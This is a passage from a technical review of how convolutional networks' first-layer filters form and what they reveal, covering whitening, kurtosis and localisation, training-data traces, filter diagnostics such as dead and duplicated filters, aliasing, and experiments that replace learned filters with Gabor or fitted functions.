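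Real networks stop before that point, so they should whiten only partly. Chowers and Weiss checked this by correlating the first layer's outputs at positions 10 pixels apart, where full whitening would give a correlation of zero. Random filters left the correlation above 0.5, about the same as in the original pixels, while trained filters reduced it to around 0.2.

Chowers and Weiss also compared the formula with the profiles of trained networks, choosing the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlation was 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, compared with about 0.1 for random starting weights. Because the step count is fitted, the formula can place its peak almost anywhere, so a match with a smooth, single-peaked profile is less surprising. In a stronger test, they amplified one component in every image patch and made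 the same change to λ in the formula, which still described the trained network's profile.

Correlations between labels and individual components are close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in a ten-class subset of ImageNet, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also requires different patches of an image to be uncorrelated, whereas neighbouring patches in photographs are strongly correlated.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the size of b settles at its average value as the dataset grows, because the fluctuations shrink. But the average shrinks just as fast, so the standard deviation stays at about 76% of the average. The formula is therefore better treated as an average over many random sets of labels than as a prediction for each set. Networks with many classes use several chance correlations at once, which may be why their profiles are smoother than this would suggest.

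A larger problem is that the linear network doesn't learn a varied set of filters. Every filter receives the same change at each step, so after training each one equals its starting weights plus a shared pattern. If the starting weights are tiny, the filters are nearly identical. AlexNet's first layer contains stripes at many angles and blobs of several colours, so the theory can at best explain the layer's total energy at each frequency.

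Another experiment suggests that the nonlinear functions also matter. Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images into ten classes by their energy in one component. For the component they show, the profiles for these labels and for random labels no longer correlated. They had expected this because the labels now depended on the patches. But a patch and its negative have the same energy, so if both are about equally common, the new labels still have almost no linear correlation with the component, and the linear theory would predict little change. The real network evidently learned from a relationship that a linear network can't use.

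### What the energy profile can't distinguish

The energy profile also leaves out what makes a Gabor function different from a wave. The example of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9 shows why. PCA and ZCA both whiten these pixels, but with different filters:

```
PCA     ( 0.51,  0.51)   ( 2.24, −2.24)
ZCA     ( 1.94, −1.22)   (−1.22,  1.94)
```

One PCA filter responds to brightness and the other to contrast, while each ZCA filter concentrates on one pixel. Yet both sets have the same energy profile, 0.51 for the sum of the pixels and 2.24 for their difference, because the ZCA outputs are the PCA outputs rotated by 45°. A rotation changes the individual filters but not the layer's total squared response to any input.

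Whitening determines the filters only up to a rotation, which for 144 filters on 12×12 patches leaves 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 angles free. Bell and Sejnowski's PCA, ZCA and ICA filters correspond to three different rotations. The PCA filters are waves across the whole patch, the ZCA filters are centred on single pixels, and the ICA filters are localised edges, but all three sets have essentially the same energy profile. A network could therefore match Chowers and Weiss's formula perfectly even if none of its filters were Gabor functions.

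Variances and correlations also contain no direct information about edges. An edge is a sum of waves of many frequencies that line up at one point. Randomly shifting the waves destroys the edge but preserves the strength of every frequency, and therefore the correlations between pixels. Olshausen and Field found that PCA gives identical-looking components for photographs and for images scrambled in this way. The formula for the energy profile would also give the same result for both. If training favours one rotation over the others, it must use something beyond correlations.

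### Kurtosis rises as the Gabor filters form

Gaussian data are fully described by their means, variances and correlations, so any further structure makes data non-Gaussian. ICA depends on such structure. In one common form, it whitens the data and then looks for the filter **w** of length 1 that maximises

E[G(**w** · **x**)],

where **x** is a patch and G measures departure from a Gaussian distribution. With G(s) = s⁴ − 3, the method maximises excess kurtosis. Replacing G with s² and leaving out the whitening gives PCA.

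In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) looked for signs of a similar process in three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs before the nonlinear function. It was near zero at the start, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during the same period, and later training sharpened them.

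The timing suggests that the networks began to use non-Gaussian structure at that stage, but part of the rise in kurtosis has a simpler explanation. A random filter responds mostly to the overall brightness of a patch, because brightness varies most. Bell and Sejnowski found that the output of their brightness filter was closer to Gaussian than those of the other filters. Even their PCA waves, which aren't localised, had an average excess kurtosis of 3.74. Kurtosis would therefore rise if a layer just moved from low to intermediate frequencies, a shift that the account based on correlations already predicts.

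To separate the two explanations, one could take AlexNet's filters at each stage of training, mix them with random rotations, which preserve the energy profile, and compare the kurtosis before and after mixing. If the original filters had consistently higher kurtosis, training would have favoured a particular rotation.

Theory suggests one reason why non-Gaussian structure might take time to affect the weights. Ricci and colleagues analysed whitened data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. Gradient descent pulls a filter towards that direction with a strength roughly proportional to the cube of the filter's overlap with it. A random filter with 363 weights has a typical overlap of 1/√363, or 0.05, and the cube of this is only 0.00014, so the filter drifts for a long time before it visibly aligns with the non-Gaussian direction. AlexNet's images aren't whitened and its task isn't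 ICA, so this is only a possible explanation for the flat start of the kurtosis curve.

They prove that FastICA, the most widely used ICA method, needs on the order of *d*⁴ examples to find the special direction in *d*-dimensional data, or about 17 billion examples for 363 dimensions. On ImageNet patches, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with a number of examples proportional to *d*², apparently because photographs are so strongly non-Gaussian.

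### What makes a filter local

Researchers can use artificial images to change the non-Gaussian structure while keeping the correlations fixed. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) generated smooth random 28×28-pixel images and passed each pixel through a saturating function, which pushes most values towards two extremes and creates sharp edges. They then trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden units to distinguish images with short-range correlations from images with long-range ones.

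The network was right more than 98% of the time. About half of its filters had become localised, with large weights in just one small region, and the other half were mixtures of waves across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same correlations but no sharp edges. This time the network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its filters were localised.

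This comparison is strong evidence that convolution isn't the sole cause. The fully connected network learned local filters without convolution to favour them, and their shapes resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task. In both sets of images, the statistics were the same at every position, so this symmetry alone isn't enough to make filters local either.

Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is

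IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

A filter with one non-zero weight has an IPR of 1, and a filter with equal weights on all 784 pixels has an IPR of 0.0013. In a related experiment, the network's error at first matched the predictions of a theory that uses only means and correlations, then departed from them at about the time the IPR rose. Networks trained on the two kinds of image also had the same error early on. The network seems to have learned from correlations first and from non-Gaussian structure later, as the ImageNet measurements also suggest.

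The excess kurtosis of the outputs fell below zero as the filters became localised, whereas in the ImageNet networks it rose. The difference comes from the images. A pixel that takes only the values −1 and 1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. If the pixels were independent, a filter's output would have an excess kurtosis of −2 times its IPR. This would be −0.5 for a filter with four equal weights and about −0.003 for one spread over the whole image. Localised filters give the least Gaussian outputs in both cases, although the sign of the excess kurtosis differs.

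*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) derives how this happens for a single ReLU unit. Early in training, the change in each weight is a driving term minus a limiting term. The limiting term depends only on correlations and mainly limits the size of the weights. The driving term depends on *a*, an average of the nearby weights relative to the unit's overall strength.

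With Gaussian pixels, the push is proportional to a, so doubling a doubles it. With pixels of −1 or 1, doubling a from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the push from 0.34 to 0.82, or 2.4 times. A region that happens to have slightly larger weights therefore grows faster than the rest, and the filter eventually concentrates there. In 26 of 28 runs on data of this kind, the equations predicted exactly which weight would be at the peak.

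This mechanism requires the values of individual pixels to have a sufficiently negative excess kurtosis. When the excess kurtosis was clearly positive, the unit learned waves. It also learned waves from a family of "elliptical" distributions, even in a case where the kurtosis of the unit's output was infinite. Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough to produce local filters in this model. Because ICA searches for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, it found local filters even in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66.

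Lufkin and colleagues point out that the filters in this model have no orientation or phase. The model explains why a filter might occupy a small region but not why it would contain stripes.

Evidence from photographs comes from a study of pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32 pixels. They removed the smallest 30% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. After ten rounds, 2.8% of the weights remained, and in many units they formed compact patches. When the researchers replaced the photographs with Gaussian images that had the same means and correlations, the surviving weights were scattered.

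The kurtosis of the units' outputs rose with almost every round of pruning. It rose less when Redman and colleagues removed all the weights in one step, and removing weights at random had no such effect. They also calculated how removing each weight on its own would change the kurtosis, and found that removing a weight pruned in a given round would, on average, increase it. But the surviving patches differed from ICA filters, so pruning doesn't simply approximate ICA.

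Redman and colleagues see a conflict with the single-unit theory, because their filters became local although the outputs had positive excess kurtosis. The two results may be compatible, because the theory's condition applies to the pixels, whereas they measured the outputs. Pixel values spread evenly between black and white have an excess kurtosis of −1.2. In photographs with such pixel values, the outputs of a filter that compares neighbouring pixels can still have strongly positive excess kurtosis, because they are close to zero in smooth areas and large at edges.

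According to Ingrosso and Goldt, fully connected networks trained to classify don't usually develop local filters without specially designed constraints. A convolutional network starts with small filters and applies them across the whole image, so it needs much less added constraint. Convolution makes local patterns easier to learn from photographs, but it doesn't determine the pattern within a filter.

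### Patterns shared across networks

If the images and the training method determine most of a filter's form, networks trained on different photographs should learn similar filters. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) looked for common patterns in versions of VGG11 with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. They split each layer's filters into single-channel pictures and calculated the principal components of these pictures.

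From the second layer onwards, the leading components were very similar across layers, filter sizes and three sets of photographs. Training on random labels produced the same patterns, slightly distorted. The result shows that the similarity between networks extends beyond the first layer, which is the one researchers can easily draw. It doesn't show that first-layer filters have a universal form, because the first layer was different.

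As with the energy profile, two networks can share all their principal components and still have different individual filters. But when Guth and Ménard fixed these shared patterns in advance and let training change only how the network combined channels, the network kept most of its accuracy.

Those combinations depended strongly on whether the labels had any meaning, although the spatial patterns themselves did not. On a scale where 0 is the similarity expected by chance and 1 is the highest that could be expected, a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels scored only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different sets of random labels were much more alike through the first five layers.

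## What the filters record about the data and the training run

Chowers and Weiss found that training on random labels leaves the first layer's energy profile nearly unchanged, so the training images must account for much of what a filter plot shows. The formula for a single training step explains how the images affect the weights. It also suggests that the filters could be used to infer properties of the images or faults in the training.

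### Each step adds up training patches

At position *i* in an image, a first-layer unit computes the weighted sum sᵢ = **w** · **p**ᵢ + b, where **p**ᵢ is the patch at that position. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The *error signal* δᵢ is the rate at which L rises as sᵢ increases, and the network calculates it by working backwards from its output. Raising one weight slightly raises sᵢ in proportion to the pixel that the weight multiplies, so the gradient is

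∂L/∂**w** = Σᵢ δᵢ **p**ᵢ,

summed over every position in every image of the batch. Gradient descent subtracts η times this sum from the weights, where η is the learning rate.

For example, a three-pixel filter might be trained on two patches. The patch (0, 0, 1) has an error signal of −2, so a larger output there would reduce the loss, and the flat patch (1, 1, 1) has an error signal of 1. The gradient is −2 × (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, −1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weights change by (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1). This moves the filter towards an edge detector, although neither patch looks like the result.

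Over a whole training run, these steps add up to

**w** = **w**₀ − η Σ δ **p**,

where **w**₀ is the random starting filter. A trained filter is therefore some leftover static plus a weighted sum of training patches. The same formula applies in later layers, but there the outputs of earlier layers replace the patches, and those outputs change during training. Two common refinements complicate the sum. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so the static fades. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, scales the step for each weight separately, so the total is no longer exactly a sum of patches.

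### Sharpness, noise and colour

In *Scratching the Surface*, Jorgenson, Heine and colleagues (2026) argue that first-layer updates can be simple enough for the sharpness, noisiness and colour distribution of the training images to show up prominently in the filters. They demonstrate this for several standard convolutional networks and datasets. The gradient formula suggests how each property could end up in the filters.

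Sharpness is the simplest case. If blurring reduces a fine pattern to a tenth of its strength in every patch, the pattern's contribution to the gradient also falls to a tenth for the same error signals. A pattern missing from every patch contributes nothing, so any trace of it in the filter is left over from the starting weights.

The effect of noise is harder to predict. Suppose 10,000 patches share a faint pattern, each has its own random noise, and all have the same error signal. When their contributions to the weight update are added, the pattern grows 10,000 times stronger, but the noise grows only about 100 times stronger because most of it cancels. Further passes through the same images don't improve this ratio, because they repeat the same noise. Noise can also make filters smoother. For a linear unit trained on squared error, pixel noise of variance σ² adds σ²|**w**|² to the average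 error. This penalises large weights and most strongly suppresses patterns that are weak in the images, which in photographs are the fine ones. A smooth filter could therefore come from blurred images or from noisy ones.

When a network trains on greyscale images copied into three channels, the red, green and blue values are equal in every patch, so the three channels of a filter receive identical gradients. Without weight decay, the differences between the channels' weights stay at their random starting values.

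Identifying an unknown property from the filters is a different task from showing that a known property leaves a mark on them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) ran a blind test of the first task by giving the language model Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, without naming the data. Two of the networks were trained on KMNIST, a set of greyscale Japanese characters, although the prompt described their input as RGB.

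The language model used the argument about identical gradients to rule out colour datasets for both networks. PyTorch starts the weights of a 3×3 colour filter between −0.192 and 0.192, so two channels can start at most 0.385 apart. The largest gaps in the two networks, both trained on KMNIST, were 0.367 and 0.345. The conclusion was correct, but the test wasn't sufficient, because two networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed under the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382. A gap above 0.385 would rule out greyscale data, but a smaller gap could come from either greyscale or colour data. A stricter test would check whether the differences between channels look like random noise or form smooth patterns, which only training on colour images could produce.

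The language model also recovered a statistic without recognising the images. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, it correctly estimated the correlation between red and green at 0.93–0.95 (the true value was 0.932), but then named the wrong dataset. It had access to the whole network, so even the correct estimate may not have come from the first layer.

There is better evidence that the frequencies in the training images affect a network as a whole. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a version with the low frequencies suppressed, then measured how strongly the output reacted to small changes at each frequency. The networks were most sensitive to the frequencies common in their own training images.

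Their explanation depends on weight decay. In a linear network with L layers and one channel, penalising the squared weights is equivalent to penalising the network's overall response to each frequency, raised to the power 2/L. With one layer, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for a response of 1 at each of two frequencies, and 4 for a response of 2 at a single frequency. With four layers, the penalties are 2 and 1.41, which favours concentrating on the most useful frequency. This is compatible with the finding that first layers partly whiten their input, boosting weak frequencies, because later layers can reverse what the first layer does. A network's overall sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to its first-layer filters.

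A much larger survey, *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), found similar distributions of filter shapes for most kinds of training image. It covered over 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks, counting each input channel's nine weights as a separate filter. Many of the differences it did find, such as those for medical scans, came from layers full of near-zero or repetitive filters. However, the survey was poorly suited to detecting the properties that Jorgenson and colleagues name, because treating channels separately discards colour contrasts and nine weights can hold little information about sharpness. It also leaves out the 7×7 first layer of a standard ResNet. Among image classifiers, the networks differed most in their earliest and last layers, so similarity across all layers doesn't imply that first layers are equally alike.

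### When only the error signals change

The gradient depends on both patches and error signals, and an older experiment shows the influence of each. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet without human labels. Their method, DeepCluster, repeatedly groups images by the network's outputs and trains the network to predict the groups. On raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues' AlexNet learned many striped filters from the same kind of images, so the difference probably comes from the training signal. Colour may be an easy way to form groups that the network can predict.

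When Caron and colleagues first passed the images through Sobel filters, which removed colour and increased local contrast, the learned filters acted as edge detectors. They couldn't learn colour because their input had none. Part of the edge detection also came from the Sobel filters, because even a plain blob of weights detects edges if its input is a map of edges.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) changed the error signals but kept the photographs. The study started with a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they pick up outlines better than flat surfaces. The researchers then trained ResNet-34 networks on the original photographs to imitate the first network's predictions, a technique called distillation. One of these "students" learned only from the predictions, and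 another from a mixture of predictions and ordinary labels.

Kihara and colleagues sorted the 64 first-layer filters into three types: smooth gradients of a single colour, contrasts between two nearly complementary colours, and Gabor-like edge detectors. They judged the types by eye, from plots that scale each filter separately, so the measurements in the table are firmer evidence. One correlation compares a filter's weights across colour channels, and the other compares its weights at neighbouring pixels and is high when the filter is smooth. Shape preference is the share of decisions that follow shape when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture.

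| | Labels only | Mixture | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between channels | 0.549 | 0.544 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between neighbouring pixels | 0.391 | 0.398 | 0.575 |
| Shape preference | 0.212 | 0.375 | 0.487 |
| Accuracy lost to fine-grained noise (points) | 29.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 73.9% | 69.7% | 53.5% |

The student that learned only from predictions has much smoother and less colourful filters. But the mixed student has almost the same filter statistics as the ordinary network, even though it relies more on shape and loses less than half as much accuracy to fine noise. Looking only at the first layer would miss this change, so Kihara and colleagues warn that it isn't confined to that layer.

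They place it mainly in the next group of layers, where the two students' filters resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the ordinary network's (an average best match of 0.161, against 0.142 and 0.135). This is weak evidence, because the best of 64 random matches between filters with 576 weights would typically score about 0.10. The channels also have no fixed order, so two networks could contain the same filters with their channels in a different order and still score close to chance.

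The smoother filters may not be due to the event camera either. The student that learned only from predictions was also trained with milder *augmentation*, the random cropping, recolouring and erasing that adds variety to training images. Kihara and colleagues argue that augmentation is unlikely to shape the filters, but *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, networks learned to match two altered copies of the same image. When the copies were simple random crops, the 11×11 filters became waves across the whole patch. Adding random changes to shape and colour made the filters much more localised. These networks were trained differently from the student, so the result doesn't show that augmentation caused the smoothness. Training a student with the same mild augmentation to imitate an ordinary photograph classifier would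 help separate the effects of the camera and the augmentation.

The order of the training images can matter too. Vogelsang (2025) trained networks on moving images that were blurred over time, and their first-layer filters came to respond to slow, smooth motion. The filters still did so after further training on clear images. Filters can therefore reflect an early stage of training that could not be inferred from the final dataset.

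### Noisy filters

People who train networks often treat noisy filters as a warning sign. The noise could be left over from the starting weights, which would suggest too little training, but how long it lasts also depends on the learning rate and weight decay. Without weight decay, it never fades. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, plain gradient descent multiplies unused weights by 0.99999 at each step, so about 37% of the noise remains after 100,000 steps and 0.7% after 500,000.

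*Get rich quick* (2024) trains small ResNets with 15×15 filters on CIFAR-10, without weight decay, from starting weights of different sizes. Networks that started with smaller weights learned much smoother filters, but all the networks reached similar accuracy, so rough filters don't necessarily mean bad data or a bad network. A weak training signal probably made InceptionV1's filters ragged, but that is also a guess, and *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* says there is no way of knowing.

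Counting the weights that remain within their starting range isn't a reliable test of training either, because a weight can change a lot without leaving that range. In Ahmed's experiments, 99.1% of first-layer weights were still in range after three updates on satellite images, compared with 95.8% in a network trained on fast-food images until it stopped improving.

Clean filters do not guarantee good performance. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) follows a ResNet18 through double descent, in which the error on new images falls, rises and falls again during training. The first-layer filters looked much the same after 13, 42 and 1,000 passes through the data.

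### Dominant, dead and duplicated filters

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used filter plots to improve AlexNet's design. During training, they saw a few first-layer filters grow much stronger than the rest. Input pixel values ran from about −128 to 128, and because a filter's gradient is a sum of input patches, large pixel values produce large steps. They fixed the problem by scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. This fault is easy to see in a plot that uses one scale for all filters, but scaling each filter separately would hide it, along with any dead filters.

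A filter can be dead without looking blank. If a unit's weighted sum plus bias is negative for every patch, the ReLU always outputs zero and no gradient reaches the weights. Weight decay then fades the filter to grey, but without it the filter keeps whatever pattern it had, which could be clear stripes with a bias too negative for any patch to overcome. A faint filter can also be useful if batch normalisation amplifies its output. The reliable way to identify dead filters is to run images through the network and count how often each unit is active.

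Duplicates are easier to confirm from the weights, because their cosine similarity is close to 1. In a layer with a stride of 1, the comparison should also allow for shifted copies. Even exact copies may not be redundant, because they respond at different levels of contrast if their biases differ.

Gavrikov and Keuper replace judgements by eye with two numbers per layer. *Sparsity* is the share of 3×3 filters whose nine weights are all close to zero. The other number is the entropy

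H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of the filters' variance along their *i*th principal component. If all the filters are scaled copies of one pattern, H is 0. If the variance is spread evenly over nine components, as in a large set of random filters, H is 0.95. When one component has half the variance and the other eight share the rest equally, H is 0.75, which is about the average for layers near the input. The average falls to 0.5 in the deepest layers.

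They call a layer random if its entropy is higher than that of simulated random filters. For 64 colour filters, which count as 192 single-channel ones, their formula gives a threshold of 0.94. They found no general threshold for too much sparsity or too little variety. Sparsity was below 1% in 56.5% of layers and above 50% in 9.9%.

Both numbers can wrongly suggest a problem in a first layer. A filter that uses only green has near-zero weights for red and blue, so two-thirds of it counts as sparse. High entropy shows only that no pattern dominates, so a well-trained layer that used all nine components equally would also count as random. Discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones, may be an example. In the survey, their filters looked almost random even after successful training. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that this happens because the networks can no longer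 tell the images apart by the end of training. Another possibility is that the filters are useful despite having no dominant pattern.

### Aliasing from a large stride

AlexNet's filters move 4 pixels at a time, which is too far to sample fine stripes correctly. A wave of 0.2 cycles per pixel advances by 0.8 of a cycle between one output and the next. The outputs are the same as for a wave that moves back by 0.2 of a cycle each time, so the feature map shows a wave that repeats every 20 pixels instead of every 5. A stride of *s* can correctly represent frequencies only up to 1/(2*s*) cycles per pixel along a row or column, which is 0.125 for a stride of 4 and 0.25 for a stride of 2.

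Zeiler and Fergus saw two problems in plots of AlexNet's features. The first-layer filters had very high or very low frequencies, with few in between, and the second-layer plots contained aliasing artefacts. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, the second-layer artefacts disappeared, and the network classified images more accurately.

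This is a good example of pictures leading to a better network, but Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the stride together, so we can't credit the improvement to the stride alone. Their evidence of aliasing came from the second layer. A first-layer plot can only show a risk of aliasing, when a filter's peak frequency is above the limit for its stride. Even then, the network isn't necessarily faulty, because its other filters may preserve the information, as they can in audio transformers.

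## Replacing learned filters to test what matters in them

A fitted function can match a filter's weights closely and still miss the part the network relies on. Researchers can check for this by replacing the filter with its fit and measuring the network's accuracy again. If the fit captures what the network uses, accuracy should barely change.

### When substitution tests the fit

Replacing learned filters with fitted ones tests the fit directly only if all the other weights stay the same. The later layers then can't adapt to the new filters, so any important error in the fit lowers accuracy. If training continues after the swap, the later layers can adapt, and high accuracy shows only that the new filters preserve enough information. Training a network from the start with fixed filters, or with filters restricted to Gabor functions, gives even less evidence about a fit, because there are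 no learned filters to match. Chowers and Weiss reached almost full accuracy on CIFAR-10 with frozen random filters, even though random noise describes trained filters poorly.

Two fits with the same error can also change the output by different amounts when they replace the filter. Consider again the filter (1, −1) and two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9. The fits (1.1, −1.1) and (1.1, −0.9) both have a squared error of 1%. The first changes the output by 0.1 times the difference between the pixels, which is 1% of the output's variance. The second changes it by 0.1 times their sum, which is 19% of the variance, because the pixels' shared brightness varies much more than the contrast between them. In photographs, a fitting error at low frequencies therefore disturbs the output more than an equally large error at high frequencies.

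### Eight filters in place of thousands

The most detailed substitution experiments use ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an image classifier built from *depthwise* layers. In a depthwise layer, each filter acts on a single feature map, so it can be plotted as a single 7×7 grey image. A separate step mixes the maps. The network has 6,624 of these filters, spread throughout its layers except the first, which is a patch embedding. The experiments therefore show how much a good-looking fit can miss, but they don't test first-layer filters.

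Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for a small set of filters that could replace all the others. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, to reduce each filter to one number between 0 and 1. They then decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers into candidate filters. They replaced every filter in the network with *a* · **g** + *b*, where **g** is the closest candidate and *a* and *b* are the scale and offset that fit best. They dropped candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy the least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten candidates remained. A second search around those ten ended with eight, which they call "master key filters".

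Without any retraining, the eight filters gave 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.0% for the original network. Eight random filters gave 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. That baseline is very easy to beat, because the best of eight random filters would typically have a correlation of only about 0.26 with a learned one. A comparison with ten candidates spaced evenly along the autoencoder's scale is more informative. Their shapes came from real filters, but they gave only 1.0%, so the choice of shapes clearly matters.

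The search picked the eight filters by their accuracy in this same network, so the 76.7% may overstate how well they work. HorNet Tiny is a better test because the search didn't use it. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 82.3% to 76.0%.

In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) then tried to replace the eight learned filters with formulas. Four of the filters are small edge detectors whose edge lies about half a pixel above, below, left or right of the centre. Two are broader edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical, with the edge exactly at the centre. The other two are a round blob and a sharpening filter, which strengthens a point relative to its surroundings.

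They modelled each edge detector as a Gaussian, adapted to the pixel grid, followed by a simple difference. The difference is (−1, 1) for the off-centre filters and (−½, 0, ½) for the centred ones. With typical widths, the weights across the edge are:

```
off-centre, σ = 0.6    0.00  −0.01  −0.12  −0.59   0.59   0.12   0.01
centred, σ = 1.1      −0.03  −0.10  −0.18   0.00   0.18   0.10   0.03
```

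The blob is a plain Gaussian, and the sharpening filter is a single point minus a multiple of the Laplacian of a Gaussian. None of the eight filters has the repeated stripes of a typical Gabor function.

### Matching the spread or matching the weights

The last step was to choose the widths of the Gaussians. Lindeberg and colleagues compared four methods by putting the resulting filters into the trained network, again without retraining. Two of the methods use the filter's *spread*, which is the variance of pixel positions weighted by the absolute values of the filter's weights. The calculation gives less importance to pixels far from the centre, because the small, irregular weights that learned filters have there would otherwise inflate the variance.

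| Method | How it chooses the widths | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Converts the learned filter's spread to a width, using the formula for a continuous Gaussian derivative | 64.0% |
| B | Finds the widths at which the model on the pixel grid has the same spread as the learned filter | 65.7% |
| C | Minimises the sum of absolute differences between the weights | 62.7% with separate horizontal and vertical widths, 61.0% with one width |
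| D | Minimises the sum of squared differences between the weights | 62.3% with separate widths, 63.8% with one width |

Matching the spread preserved accuracy better than minimising the pixelwise error. Method B beat the best pixelwise fit by 1.9 points, although method A's lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. Allowing separate widths in method D can only reduce the squared error, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and gave one filter a width of zero in one direction. Ranking fits by squared error alone could therefore favour one that works worse in the network.

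The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixelwise methods, though. Lindeberg and colleagues fixed the strength of each learned filter before fitting the widths, then chose the strength again when putting the model into the network. Strength affects the pixelwise error but not the filter's spread. They acknowledge that searching over more parameters at once might improve the pixelwise fits. Methods A and B also used a pixelwise fit for the sharpening filter, so the differences in accuracy come from the other seven filters.

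The eight learned filters gave 76.7% accuracy, and replacing them with the best formulas, those from method B, lowered accuracy by another 11 points. The formulas may still describe each layer well, because errors build up over the network's 18 depthwise layers. If every layer preserved 98.7% of the accuracy, accuracy would still fall from 83.0% to about 65.7%.

### What retraining hides

Lindeberg and colleagues also trained the network with method B's filters frozen. After 300 passes through ImageNet, it reached 82.5% accuracy, averaged over three runs. The network reached 82.7% with the eight learned filters frozen instead, and an ordinary network reached 82.8%. Training the other weights reduced the gap between the formulas and the learned filters from 11 percentage points to 0.15.

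Lindeberg and colleagues treat the 82.5% accuracy as strong support for their models. It is good evidence that a network can reach high accuracy with eight simple filters, but it is a poor measure of how closely the formulas describe the learned filters, because the network's other weights had adapted to the simple filters.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the shapes but let training adjust the widths, which raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points even though the widths changed considerably. For one of the centred edge detectors, the average width across the edge fell from 1.1 to about 0.6 pixels. Accuracy hardly depends on the width once the rest of the network can adapt, so accuracy can't confirm that a fitted width is right.

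The frozen networks also benefited from ordinary training. Their other weights came from a network pre-trained with unrestricted filters, and a fully trained network determined where each of the eight filters went. The blob filled 63% of the positions, the sharpening filter 14% and the edge detectors 23%. Shuffling these assignments before training would show how much they contribute.

### Swapping first-layer filters for Gabor functions

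Filus, Domańska and Klamka (2024), in *Evaluating Convolutional Neural Networks via measuring similarity of their first-layer filters*, replace filters in the first layer itself. The accompanying code, iitis' *Replacing the CNN first-layer filters with the Gabor filters* (2022), generates Gabor functions with a range of wavelengths, angles, phases and widths, then replaces each first-layer filter of a pretrained network with the function with the highest cosine similarity to it. The test images include everyday photographs, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and a set from a competition on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it.

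The code can also generate a bank of random filters of the same size as a baseline. As with fitting, small filters are easier to match by chance. The best of 1,000 random candidates would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.44 with a single-channel 7×7 filter, but 0.86 with a 3×3 one. If VGG16, whose filters are 3×3, stays accurate when Gabor filters replace the learned ones, the Gabor shape may have little to do with it. The same result in ResNet, whose filters are 7×7, would be stronger evidence that the shape matters.

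Cosine similarity compares the shapes of two filters but ignores their magnitudes. A replacement therefore has to be rescaled to the magnitude of the original. Otherwise the biases and batch normalisation that follow will be applied to values of the wrong size, and accuracy could fall even if the shape were perfect. Colour has to be matched too, because copying one grey Gabor function into all three channels would remove any colour contrast.

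### Training within the Gabor family

In *GaborNet*, the first-layer filters are always Gabor functions, and training adjusts their parameters. The filters start from a bank of five frequencies and eight orientations. The table compares this network with an ordinary one of the same design on new images, at or near the end of training.

| Images | Ordinary first layer | Gabor first layer |
|---|---|---|
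| Dogs vs Cats, 25,000 photographs | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| AffectNet, facial expressions | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, using AlexNet | 56.7% | 56.0% |

The paper suggests that Gabor filters don't help on ImageNet because its images contain fewer Gabor-like features. This is unlikely, since AlexNet learned striped filters from ImageNet. A simpler explanation for why Gabor filters don't help is that a network can learn good filters without them from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

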